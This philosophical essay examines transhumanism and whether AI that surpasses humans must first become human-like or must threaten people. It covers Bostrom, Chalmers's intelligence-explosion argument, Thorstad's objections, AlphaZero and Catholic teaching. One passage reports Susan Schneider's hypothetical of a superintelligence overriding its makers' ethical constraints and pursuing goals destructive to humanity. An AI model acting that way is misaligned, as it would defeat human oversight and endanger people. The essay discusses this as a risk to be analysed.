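# AI that surpasses humanity: the transhumanist view, and whether superhuman machines must threaten people

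## What surpassing humanity means, and the two claims at issue

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond the present limits of human bodies and minds. Its supporters write about longer lives, sharper memories and the end of disease. They also write about superintelligence, an intellect that far outperforms humans in almost every domain of interest. Many of them expect superintelligent machines and welcome them.

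Two claims about such machines are at issue. The precondition claim is that a machine must attain a human-like nature before it can exceed humans. The threat claim is that a machine that exceeds humans is dangerous to them for that reason. Neither claim is obvious once one specifies in what respect the machine exceeds people.

### From Huxley to the Declaration

The biologist Julian Huxley named the view transhumanism in 1957, although the Canadian philosopher William Douw Lighthall had used the word in 1940. Huxley's *Transhumanism*, a short essay that the journal *Ethics in Progress* reprinted in 2015, does not discuss thinking machines. He argued that most people live far below their capacities, and that humanity as a whole could outgrow its present condition once it had explored what human nature allows. He hoped to achieve this through education, slower population growth, less ugly towns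 and techniques of spiritual experience, which he thought people could learn much as they learn tennis. He described the goal as "man remaining man, but transcending himself", which fits a little oddly with his closing hope for an existence as different from ours as ours is from that of Peking man.

The organised movement came a generation later. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes how scattered groups of enthusiasts for life extension, space colonies and cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) found one another in the 1990s, largely through an internet mailing list. In early 1998 he and David Pearce, a British utilitarian thinker, founded the World Transhumanist Association. That April, *Transhumanist Declaration* (Bostrom, 1998) announced the group's statement of principles. In this message Bostrom repeated the definition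 of transhumanism he used to give in conversation: "we can and should use technology to overcome our biological limitations".

Twenty-two people drafted *The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998), an eight-point statement whose present wording dates from March 2009. They look forward to overcoming aging, involuntary suffering and confinement to Earth. They also accept that there are realistic scenarios in which people lose most or all of what they value, and they want reducing existential risks to be an urgent and well-funded priority. The seventh point advocates the well-being of all sentience, including non-human animals and "any future artificial intellects". So from early on the movement saw advanced machines as possible beneficiaries of moral concern, as well as possible tools and hazards.

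Bostrom (2003), in the FAQ he compiled for the association, defined posthumans as possible future beings whose basic capacities exceed those of present humans so radically that they are no longer unambiguously human by current standards. A posthuman might be a person after a long series of modifications, an upload (a mind copied from a brain into a computer), or a wholly synthetic artificial intelligence. The last option departs from Huxley's idea of man remaining man while transcending himself, because people build something else that does the transcending. A critic in The New Atlantis summed up the expectation as intelligence ending up in machines rather than in man.

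In Gizmodo's *Beyond the Human Race and Human Racism*, a transhumanist writer worries that talk of "posthumans" suggests a clean break from humanity, and so helps people who believe that clear boundaries define humanness and that nobody may cross them.

Where such boundaries would lie depends on what human nature means. Here it means the traits held to make a being human, such as a living body, consciousness, emotion, social attachment and conscience. Authors disagree about which traits belong on the list, and some decline to give one. According to *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, for example, the political theorist Francis Fukuyama bases equal human dignity on a "Factor X" that all people share and that he leaves undefined.

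### Four ways to surpass a person

A machine can surpass people at a particular task. A chess program that beats the world champion may be unable to do anything else.

Surpassing people in general capability is a much larger achievement. A single system would be able to do any job now done at a desk, from the accounts to the legal work, better than the person who does it today. Sam Altman, who went on to lead OpenAI, distinguished narrow from general-purpose machine intelligence in a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*. He also complained that when a program gets really good at chess or the quiz show Jeopardy, people decide the problem was never that hard. He had a point, though the reaction is partly reasonable, since chess turned out to require less than people had assumed. The threshold is usually called human-level AI, meaning a system that matches people across most intellectual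 tasks, whether or not it works the way they do internally.

A machine could also surpass people in the traits that make up human nature. For example, a machine working as a nurse might feel more sympathy for its patients than any human nurse does. It would have to feel the sympathy, because a machine that only acted as a sympathetic nurse would might surpass nurses at nursing and still have no sympathy. Transhumanists hope for gains of this sort, at least for themselves. Bostrom lists a greater capacity for pleasure, love, artistic appreciation and serenity among the things that would-be posthumans want.

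The last sense of surpassing humanity concerns moral worth. A machine would surpass a person in this sense if rescuers at a fire could save only one of them and ought to save the machine because its life mattered more. Few people believe this of any machine, and the transhumanist texts do not argue for it. Bostrom argues that moral status should not depend on species. He mentions other possible bases for it, including sentience and the capacity for autonomous moral choice, and holds that any being able to feel pain has some moral status. He says that posthuman persons could have at least the status that humans have now, which leaves open whether theirs could be higher.

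These four need not occur together. The chess program wins every game but has no claim to be rescued. A mouse can't play chess, yet on Bostrom's view it has some claim to be rescued because it can suffer. The system that does every desk job might feel nothing. One can also imagine a machine that is affectionate and conscientious but hopeless at accounts. People already distinguish ability from worth in one another, since nobody thinks rescuers should carry out the chess champion first.

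### Definitions by performance

The oldest definition still in regular use comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he called a machine ultraintelligent if it could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The computers of Good's day fell well short of this definition. He considered them faster and more accurate than people at routine calculation, but less imaginative.

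Bostrom's definitions are similar. In an early essay, *What is Transhumanism?*, he described superintelligence as artificial intelligence that could beat the most gifted people in nearly every field, and he counted social skills and practical wisdom among those fields, along with creative work in science. His 2014 definition, given at the start of this section, is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest.

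Good and Bostrom both define superhuman intelligence by what it can do, and neither requires it to have a body, feelings or a conscience. Bostrom includes social skills and practical wisdom, but as abilities in which a machine might surpass people, and a person can use excellent social skills to defraud others. Of the four senses, both definitions concern general capability and leave human nature and moral worth open.

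Bostrom distinguishes weak superintelligence, which is a human intellect running at higher speed, from strong superintelligence, which is qualitatively smarter. An uploaded human mind running a thousand times faster than a brain would be weakly superintelligent and might have a human character. He illustrates the strong kind by pointing out that no amount of speed would turn a dog's brain into the equivalent of a human intellect. There may be kinds of intelligence as far beyond ours as ours is beyond a dog's, and the definition of superintelligence doesn't specify what a mind of that kind would be like.

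### The precondition claim

As an argument, the precondition claim runs like this:

1. A machine must equal human beings before it can exceed them.
2. Human beings owe their abilities to their nature: to their bodies, feelings, attachments and conscience.
3. Therefore a machine must have a nature like theirs before it can exceed them.

The conclusion needs the further premise that only something with that nature could have those abilities. Without it, "equal" shifts from meaning equal in capability in the first line to equal in nature in the third. The second line concerns how people acquired their abilities, and there may be other ways to acquire them. For example, a pocket calculator divides correctly without having learned arithmetic as people do.

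Even the first line is less secure than it looks. Chess programs overtook the best human players long before any program could hold a decent conversation. A machine might pass people at one task after another and already be far ahead at all the others when it reaches the last, so that its overall ability never equals theirs. Human-level capability could defensibly be seen as a stage on the way to superhuman capability, and the philosopher David Chalmers argues along these lines, but this view does not cover feelings or conscience.

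Good thought that designers of an ultraintelligent machine would have to learn more about how people think, how their brains work, or both. This is a condition on the designers, so it doesn't support the claim. They could learn a great deal from the brain and still build something that works differently.

Bostrom described three routes to superintelligence. Programmers might discover the brain's learning rules and run them on a computer, and the machine would then have to learn from experience, as an infant does. They might upload a particular person and then enhance the copy. Or they might combine older AI methods with genetic algorithms, which breed programs by variation and selection, and this could produce a superintelligence that does not closely resemble a human brain. The first two routes would make the precondition claim look true, because either would probably produce a human-like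 machine. But the claim holds only if every route does so, and a single superhuman machine without a human-like nature would refute it.

Anyone who accepts the precondition claim and also believes that no machine can have a human nature must conclude that no machine will ever surpass us, and so has no reason to prepare for one that does.

### The threat claim

The second claim can take this form:

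1. A superhuman machine is more capable than any person.
2. The more capable party can get its way against the less capable.
3. Therefore a superhuman machine is dangerous to people.

A superhuman machine's ability to get its way is not, by itself, a reason to think it would harm people. A patient under anaesthetic is entirely at the surgeon's mercy but is usually safe, because the surgeon is trying to help.

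The argument also conflates capability, goals and power over the world. Capability is what a system can do, and how well. Goals are the outcomes that a system chooses its actions to bring about. A system that chooses its actions this way is an agent, but a system can be very capable without being much of an agent. Power over the world is what a system can actually change, through money, machinery, network access or people who will do as it asks. A brilliant strategist in a locked cell is capable but has hardly any power. The second premise is plausible if it is about power, but the first premise is only about capability.

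It is easy to move from the claim that AI will surpass humanity to the claim that it must threaten people without arguing for the second. In 1993 the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. In the two sentences that *A History of Transhumanist Thought* quotes from him, he gives no reason why the first event would lead to the second.

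The philosopher Susan Schneider does connect them. In The Humanist's *Can Humanism Survive the Coming Transhumanist Revolution?*, she argues that a system might override its makers' ethical constraints as it evolves, and that its primary goal "could be something that leads to our destruction". In a networked world, she adds, it could build whatever robots its goals required, and she cannot see what it would need people for. Her argument rests mainly on the machine's goals and power, which superior intelligence makes effective. This is a better argument than the threat claim, but it establishes only that such a machine could be dangerous, not how likely it is to have a destructive goal. Bostrom's later argument from goals to danger is an attempt to fill that gap.

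Good did not accept the threat claim. He opened his paper by stating that the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. He also attached a condition that people often leave out when they quote him. In the fuller passage on the e-book service Bookmate, the machine is the last invention people need to make only if it is "docile enough" to explain how they can control it. Bostrom argued that the builders of a superintelligence should make friendliness to humans its top goal and, before running it, make a strong case that launching it would be safer than the alternatives. Both men thought a superhuman machine could go badly wrong, but not that it would do so just because it was superhuman.

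Rejecting the threat claim therefore does not mean calling superhuman machines safe. They might all turn out to be dangerous because of how companies train them or what people let them control. A human-like nature would not guarantee that they were safe either. Bostrom remarks that Hitler was a human monster, and he asks both people and superintelligences to be humane.

Transhumanists disagree about this. Some hope to merge with AI, some would welcome being replaced by it, and some, including Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, became the best-known people warning of its dangers. The debate continues within the movement. Wood, for example, objects that Max More, who wrote the first modern definition of transhumanism, treats the choice as one between stopping advanced AI out of fear and hurrying towards its benefits.

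## Chalmers's argument from human-level to superhuman AI, and the systems that test it

The precondition claim can mean at least three things, and evidence against one of them may leave the others standing.

On a logical reading, it means that whatever exceeds a quantity must first equal it. A girl who grows taller than her father is at some moment exactly his height, because height is a single quantity, she starts out shorter, and she grows without jumps. But a carpenter can make a door taller than the old one without first making one of the old height. Machine intelligence could resemble either case. A program usually improves gradually during training, but the finished program may be far better than anything its makers had before. Intelligence may also not be a single quantity like height, and even where the logical reading holds, it concerns only amounts.

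On a developmental reading, the claim is a prediction that machines will go through a human-like stage. It would come true if, for example, engineers reached superhuman AI by copying brains or by training machines to imitate people. Someone can make this prediction and still agree that other routes to superhuman AI exist.

On the essential reading, general intelligence requires human traits, which is the premise missing from the argument for the claim. People keep away from cliff edges because they fear falling. The essential reading is true only if nothing except fear, or something very like it, could keep an agent away from the edge, and if the same goes for the other traits on the list. A machine that estimated the chance of falling and kept its distance accordingly would be a small counterexample. The other two readings allow a machine without a human nature to outdo us, so anyone who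 hopes this can never happen needs the essential reading.

### From AI to AI+ to AI++

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's remark about an intelligence explosion into an argument with numbered premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. He uses plain "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is superintelligence, which he places at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

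1. Before long, there will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++.
4. Therefore, before too long, there will be AI++.

Chalmers qualifies every line of the argument with "absent defeaters." A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban, or a lack of interest. His timescales are loose, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon" meaning within decades. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, although he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

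He also stipulates that intelligence is a matter of behaviour alone, meaning the outputs a system produces or would produce. This sets aside the objection of philosophers such as John Searle, who hold that a machine could duplicate our behaviour and still understand nothing. The stipulation matters for the precondition claim because "human-level" in the premises describes performance, so a system that felt nothing and cared about nobody could satisfy all of them.

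Chalmers gives two main arguments for the first premise. One, the emulation argument, is that the brain is a machine, that we will be able to emulate it (simulate its workings closely enough to reproduce its patterns of behaviour), and that an emulated brain would be AI. He thinks the brain is a machine, meaning a system of parts that interact according to laws, because every other organ seems to be one. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose object that human thinking goes beyond what any algorithm can do. Chalmers replies that AI need not be an algorithm. If the brain uses certain quantum processes, as Penrose thinks, engineers could build something that uses them too. An opponent could also argue that a nonphysical mind steers the brain. Chalmers sees little evidence for this, but he doesn't consider the matter settled.

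The evolutionary argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too, and much faster. A critic could reply that evolution got enormously lucky, or that its history was too complex for anyone to repeat.

Only the emulation argument implies a humanlike AI, because Chalmers expects an emulation to share the basic values of the person it copies. The evolutionary argument shows at most that human-level intelligence is attainable, and leaves open what kind of system would attain it. Chalmers doubts that anyone will write the program by hand, but mentions machine learning and artificial evolution as possible means. A reader who distrusts brain emulation can therefore still accept the first premise.

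The second premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, a way of making intelligent systems that people can easily improve to get more intelligent ones. If AI comes from such a method, somebody will improve the method, and AI+ will follow. Learning algorithms look extendible, because programmers can refine the algorithm and train for longer. Having children is not extendible, at least for now, because, as Chalmers points out, better sex does not produce more intelligent babies.

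Brain emulation is not clearly extendible either, because improving an emulation makes it a more accurate copy of a brain without making it more intelligent. Chalmers therefore expects this route, which copies human beings most faithfully, to stall at human level unless something supplements it. Engineers might run the emulations faster, alter them, or use them to look for another method. If the essential reading were true, one would expect the most human-like machines to be the best placed to surpass us, but on Chalmers's account they are not.

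Chalmers finds it hard to believe the objection that humans are at or near the upper limit of intelligence, because it would be surprising if evolution had happened to reach that limit so recently.

### What the proportionality thesis has to deliver

Chalmers bases his third premise on Good's reasoning that better designers will design still better designers. He says this reasoning depends mainly on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

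Suppose people create a system $\delta$ times as intelligent as themselves, where $\delta$ is greater than 1. The proportionality thesis implies that this system can create another at least $\delta$ times as intelligent as itself, and so on. After $n$ generations, intelligence is at least $\delta^n$ times the human level. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last ($\delta = 1.1$), a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations.

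Chalmers acknowledges that the thesis might fail. A 10% gain might lead to only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The table compares steady gains, gains that halve each generation, and gains that shrink more slowly, where the second is 10% divided by two, the third is 10% divided by three, and so on. It sets human intelligence at 1.

| Generations | Steady 10% | Halving gains | Gentler decline |
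|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.21 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.21 | 1.33 |
| 50 | 117 | 1.21 | 1.56 |

If gains halve each generation, intelligence levels off near 1.21, roughly what steady growth reaches in two generations. With the gentler decline, intelligence never levels off, but it would take about sixty billion billion generations to increase a hundredfold, so the absence of a ceiling means little in practice. An explosion needs gains that hold up for dozens of generations.

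These figures also assume that intelligence can be multiplied. Chalmers knows that many people doubt this, so he offers a version of the argument that avoids the word. It requires some capacity G, such as programming ability, whose growth brings proportionate growth in the ability to create systems with more of G. A large enough increase in G must also always produce some increase in another capacity H that we care about, such as the ability to do science. Chalmers concedes that this link may be weak for some capacities, and he finds it more plausible for science than for happiness. Machines might become brilliant programmers without becoming any wiser.

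Chalmers adds that the process could in principle start below the human level. A system well below us in overall intelligence could set it off if it could improve itself or design better successors. He doubts that such systems exist, since humans are the clearest case of designers who can do this. If one did exist, then on the logical reading it would still pass through human-level intelligence, perhaps only briefly, even if nobody deliberately built a human-like machine.

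### Thorstad's objection from diminishing returns

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, grants for the sake of argument that machines may come close to human intelligence, but he disputes the growth that is supposed to follow. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the fish in the shallows are easy to catch and each catch takes longer once they are gone. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) yielded more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it yielded less than one. Research on semiconductors became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad argues that this difficulty comes from the problems themselves, so more capable researchers will not remove it.

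He has other reasons for doubt. One slow component can hold back a whole process. If engineers can speed up only nine-tenths of an algorithm, it will run at most ten times faster, however fast that part becomes. Chip makers are also nearing limits set by the size of atoms and the cost of factories. And exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains in measured performance in chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting.

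Thorstad also criticizes the evidence Chalmers gives for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers thinks Alan Turing's design ability was only a little greater than an average person's, yet it allowed Turing to design a computer when an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when good ideas were easy to find. He adds that the example conflates intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries were surely more intelligent than he was and designed no computers. Both replies seem right, and the Turing example can't support a claim about fifty generations of machines.

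However, his evidence from chess and Go is weaker than it looks. Players' strength is usually given as an Elo rating, on which a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. Each further 200 points roughly triples the odds again. So if a program's rating rises linearly, its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Chalmers had warned that a suitably compressed scale of intelligence could make his argument fail. It's hard to say which scale is right, and without knowing that, calling progress "linear" does not mean much.

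The best reply to the fishing argument is that progress depends on the number of researchers as well as on how hard the remaining ideas are to find. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling throughout that eighteenfold fall in productivity because the industry added more labour and money. Thorstad calls this unsustainable, and for human labour he is probably right. But if AI systems do the research, each improvement also adds to the supply of researchers. Suppose each doubling of capability also doubles the amount of research the machines do in a month. If each doubling requires one and a half times as much research as the one before, and the first takes twelve months, the second takes nine and the third less than seven. If each requires three times as much, they take twelve, eighteen and twenty-seven months. Returns diminish in both cases, so showing that they diminish is not enough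 to establish whether progress will speed up or slow down.

*Rebooting the singularity*, a reply to Thorstad and other sceptics by Tom Davidson of Forethought Research and a co-author, models mathematically when such rapid growth would occur. It also separates a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one, and argues that the weak version is easier to defend and nearly as worrying. In an online discussion of the paper, a reader objected to counting copies of an AI as extra researchers, since every copy has the same ideas and blind spots. One of the writers asked him to imagine duplicating Ava, a talented engineer. Her copies could retrain and think of new things, whereas a firm that keeps hiring from a fixed pool of people ends up with weaker and weaker recruits. The reader agreed about the first few copies but thought that a company staffed entirely by Avas would suffer from groupthink.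 A tenth Ava would probably still be useful, but by the thousandth the reader is probably right.

How fast machines would improve therefore remains open. This matters less to the precondition claim than it may seem, because Thorstad's doubts are mostly about AI++. He allows that diminishing returns may be no great obstacle to research "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond what we know now. Even if each gain is half the one before, the last machine in the table is about a fifth more intelligent than the people who started the process. The dispute also does not depend on human nature, since Thorstad never suggests that the machines would stop improving because they had no bodies or feelings.

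### AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

Chalmers was writing about systems nobody had built. Engineers have since built programs that went from beginner to superhuman, though only in narrow fields, and we can check how they got there.

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, defeated Lee Sedol, who had won eighteen international titles at the board game Go. Early versions of AlphaGo began by imitating people, training on thousands of games by human amateurs and professionals (Silver and Hassabis 2017, *AlphaGo Zero*), and then improved by playing against themselves. At that point the developmental reading looked quite good, at least for Go.

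The next version, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games at all. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, started with a neural network whose settings were random, and gave it only the rules. For any position on the board the network produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. A search procedure then looks ahead from that position, running 1,600 simulations per move, and arrives at a better set of probabilities than the network had by itself. The program plays both sides of a game this way until somebody wins. Training then adjusts the network to reduce this quantity:

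$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $z$ is the actual result of the game and $v$ is the result the network predicted, so the first term shrinks as the network's predictions improve. The second term shrinks as the network's move probabilities, $\mathbf{p}$, come closer to the better ones that the search found, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. The last term keeps the network's settings, $\theta$, from growing too large. None of the terms includes human play. A better network improves the search, which then gives the network better moves to learn from.

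After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero had overtaken the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games against itself, it defeated that version 100 games to 0 under the original match conditions.

DeepMind's researchers also trained a second network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. This network was stronger at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught program beat it within the first day of training. Systems that learned from people could still reach superhuman play. AlphaGo Master, which used human games and features, beat leading professionals 60–0 online before losing 89–11 to an AlphaGo Zero that had trained for forty days.

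AlphaGo Zero passed through human strength, as the logical reading requires, within hours. But it did not learn in a human order, so a person and a program can be equally strong without knowing the same things. Its early games were full of greedy captures, like a beginner's. It discovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later dropped some of them for variations nobody had known. It learned ladders much later, though human beginners learn about these long chains of captures almost at once.

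Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, applied almost the same method to other games and called the result AlphaZero. In chess, it overtook Stockfish, then one of the strongest programs in the world, after four hours of training. That figure is a little misleading, since 5,000 of Google's specialised chips were producing the games. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. Chess programs had already been beating the best humans for two decades, so AlphaZero was well beyond any person.

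AlphaZero resembles human players in some ways, though it didn't learn by copying them. It found each of the twelve most popular human openings and played them often. It also concentrated on promising positions, examining about 80,000 a second while Stockfish examined 70 million. Silver and colleagues call this approach arguably more "human-like". Some openings are good, and anyone who plays enough chess will find them. A superhuman machine could come to resemble us in other areas because it faced the same problems.

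These programs refute the essential reading for Go and chess. Its defenders can fairly reply that it was about general intelligence, which AlphaZero lacks. DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game, and as *Learning to Play* (2026) points out, a network trained on shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, can't play Go well. Board games also have exact rules, a perfect simulator and a clear winner, all of which nursing and diplomacy lack.

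### Learning from human text, and then from experience

The most general AI systems so far started by learning from people, as one would expect on the developmental reading. A large language model learns by predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection of human writing, and its developers then train it further on examples and ratings from human experts.

David Silver led the AlphaGo work, and Richard Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, with a reward for success. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that imitating people can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level but probably can't produce superhuman intelligence across many important subjects. A new theorem is not in the training data, because nobody has proved it yet. Human ratings have a similar drawback. If an expert judges a cake recipe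 only by reading it, the system will never learn that a recipe the expert dislikes would have tasted wonderful. Silver and Sutton want rewards to come from what happens in the world, which can include a person eating the cake and reporting on it.

Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language, so that a computer can check every step. It started from about a hundred thousand proofs that people had written over many years, then generated a hundred million more through reinforcement learning. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Silver and Sutton say that it proves theorems quite differently from human mathematicians.

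Silver and Sutton also expect machine reasoning to move away from human reasoning. Language models now reason in words before they answer, often in steps modelled on human reasoning, but Silver and Sutton doubt that human language is the best medium. They suggest that a machine trained only on the thinking of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by appealing to spirits. People moved beyond such explanations by making hypotheses and running experiments, and Silver and Sutton think machines will have to do the same. They accept that moving away from human reasoning could make future systems harder to interpret.

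Their claim that systems trained on human data "cannot go beyond existing human knowledge" may be true of humanity's knowledge as a whole, but such a system could still know more than any one person. A model that had only absorbed what people already know could be competent in pharmacology, read Portuguese contracts and date a Chinese vase. No single person can do all of that, so imitation alone can take a machine past any individual in breadth, though not in depth.

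The essential reading requires the machine itself to have the human traits, and learning from human text does not show that it does. A historian can learn what a siege was like from soldiers' letters without ever having been a soldier. If general systems have to learn from human text, a defender of the essential reading could fairly say that human nature may contribute indirectly, since people with bodies and feelings wrote the text. Perhaps nobody could have built a general system so soon without it. Whether such a machine understands what it has read is a further question, which the next case takes up.

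The developmental reading is better supported, but only in a weak form. A language model goes through a stage of imitating people, but it imitates people of all kinds. It can write like a physicist or a sulky teenager on request, without having had a career or an adolescence. Silver and Sutton's own history of the field also counts against any claim that this stage was inevitable. Researchers were already pursuing self-taught systems before language models arrived, then largely gave up that approach because training on human text was a quicker way to get broad abilities. Self-taught systems had not progressed from simulated games to the messy problems of ordinary life, and perhaps they never would have. That is a reason to expect current systems to use human data, but it does not establish whether AI could be developed without it.

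### Does "human level" name a stage?

Current systems are far better than most people at some things and worse at others. FrontierMath Tier 4, from the research group Epoch AI, is a set of mathematics problems so hard that very few people could solve nearly all of them. According to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026), the best model solved about 5% of the original problems in July 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 in September 2026.

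ARC-AGI-3 consists of interactive puzzle environments, all of which people can solve. When the test came out in March 2026, the best models scored below 1%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software that connects a model to the puzzles. It scored 99.9% with software that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what information stays available to the model. The same model therefore either falls well short of people or matches them depending on the software around it, much as people do better at puzzles when they can take notes.

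AI systems are also weak at long tasks. METR, an organisation that tests them, measures how long a task can be, in working time for a skilled human, before a model's success rate falls to 50%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) puts an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and METR does not consider its measurements reliable beyond 16 hours. That is two working days, but a 50% success rate would be unacceptable in an employee. At OpenAI, people still had to step in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour research tasks that its agents completed successfully, according to *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026).

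For a single skill, "human level" is a real but often short stage. AlphaGo Zero passed through the whole range of human Go ability in about a day. General intelligence may never have such a stage, because machines overtake people at different tasks at different times. One could average a system's scores across tasks and find the date when that average reached the human one, but the date would depend on how much weight each task, such as solving puzzles, was given.

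Chalmers's argument doesn't need such a date. In the version that avoids the word "intelligence", the ability to design better AI systems has to reach a certain level. A machine could have that ability and still be worse than a ten-year-old at something else.

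## Magnifica Humanitas and the denial that a machine can have a human nature

The essential reading of the precondition claim can't reassure anyone by itself. Even if general intelligence requires human traits, machines might acquire them unless something prevents it, and the Catholic Church teaches that something does. The Church's most prominent statement on the subject is Leo XIV's *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), an encyclical, or letter of papal teaching. He dated it 15 May, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII's encyclical on industrial society, and released it ten days later.

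Leo XIV denies that AI has a body, experience, a conscience or relationships as people have them. At the launch, Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández (2026), who heads the Vatican's office for doctrine, gave the theological reason that the human person has a spiritual dimension which God creates directly and no technological system can reproduce. If he is right, engineers could not give a machine a human nature, however much they improved it.

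### What the Church concedes to machines

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence that Pope Francis approved, makes the case in more detail. It distinguishes two meanings of "intelligence". AI researchers use the word functionally, calling a system intelligent if it gives suitable responses, however it arrives at them. In the Christian tradition, intelligence belongs to the whole person and involves loving, choosing, desiring and having a body.

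The Vatican concedes that AI often produces text and images faster and more skilfully than people can, and that it can supersede them in fields such as image recognition and medical diagnosis. But on the Vatican's account, AI has "sophisticated abilities to perform tasks, but not the ability to think".

The argument for this draws on Thomas Aquinas, who distinguished two modes of human intelligence: reason, which works through a question step by step, and intellect, which grasps a truth directly. A student may check every line of a proof and only later see why the theorem had to be true. The Vatican describes AI as confined to a logical and mathematical framework, which at best resembles checking the proof line by line.

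The Vatican also argues that human intelligence develops through growing up in a body, among other people. A person can learn from an illness, a reconciliation or a sunset, while a machine has at most records of such experiences. For the same reason, the Vatican holds that AI can simulate empathy but not feel it. It also holds that only a human being is a moral agent, who decides freely and answers for the consequences.

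It is not quite clear how permanent the Vatican thinks these limits are. It writes that AI "cannot currently replicate" moral discernment, which suggests that a later model might. But a footnote adds that even a future general AI that appeared truly intelligent would remain merely functional. No experiment could refute this claim, because passing every test would only show that a machine performs well. For the same reason, the claim can't help us predict how well machines will perform.

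So the Church's teaching supports the precondition claim less than it seems to. If intelligence includes love and conscience, no machine can exceed human intelligence without becoming something like a person, and the essential reading is true by definition. But the Vatican accepts that machines already outperform humans in some areas in the functional sense, and it names no level of performance that they cannot reach. A program could take a radiologist's job without having the fuller kind of intelligence.

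A Catholic who believes in angels can't also believe that only a being with a human nature could surpass the human intellect. The International Theological Commission's *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?*, a study of Christian anthropology whose publication Leo XIV approved in February 2026, quotes the psalm in which God makes human beings a little lower than the angels. Aquinas took angels to be intellects without bodies, which understand at once what people have to work out. An angel has had no childhood and no illnesses, yet it surpasses people in understanding. Nor can such a Catholic accept that any intellect greater than ours must threaten us, since the tradition has guardian angels as well as devils. Believing in angels doesn't, however, commit Catholics to thinking that engineers could build one.

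### The dispute over "more than human"

The National Catholic Register's *Human Dignity and Human Frailty at the Heart of ‘Magnifica Humanitas’* quotes Leo XIV's description of transhumanism as the use of technology to increase people's performance and capabilities. He says posthumanists go further, rejecting the idea that humanity is the centre of everything and imagining a blending of people, machines and the environment. The radical ones, in his account, look forward to humanity surpassing itself in a new stage of evolution.

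Leo XIV accepts that people can go beyond the present human condition through grace, the help that God gives freely. One part of the encyclical calls this "The authentic 'more than human'". The International Theological Commission likewise ends by presenting "divinisation", a share in God's own life, as the true way of becoming human. Julian Huxley also hoped that people would transcend themselves, but he expected them to do it by their own efforts. In the Church's view, a person who receives this gift is still a human being with a body and has not been replaced. Leo XIV accordingly rejects the idea that humanity should be replaced or surpassed, which sets him against the writers who would welcome AI as our successor.

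Fernández objects to transhumanism because it makes overcoming every limit the ultimate ideal. He is grateful for modern medicine and thinks everyone should be, but medicine overcomes limits too. Most people would count curing an eighty-year-old's heart disease as medicine, and many transhumanists would say the same about preventing the disease until she was 150. It is hard to say where between the two, if anywhere, healing becomes a refusal to accept limits.

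Both groups can object to how the Vatican describes them. The International Theological Commission accuses transhumanism of a naively uncritical view of progress and calls it distinctly anthropocentric (centred on human beings). Yet the movement's own statement of principles, the Transhumanist Declaration, makes existential risk a priority and extends its concern beyond human beings. The charge of naivety may fit some transhumanists very well, but it does not fit the Declaration.

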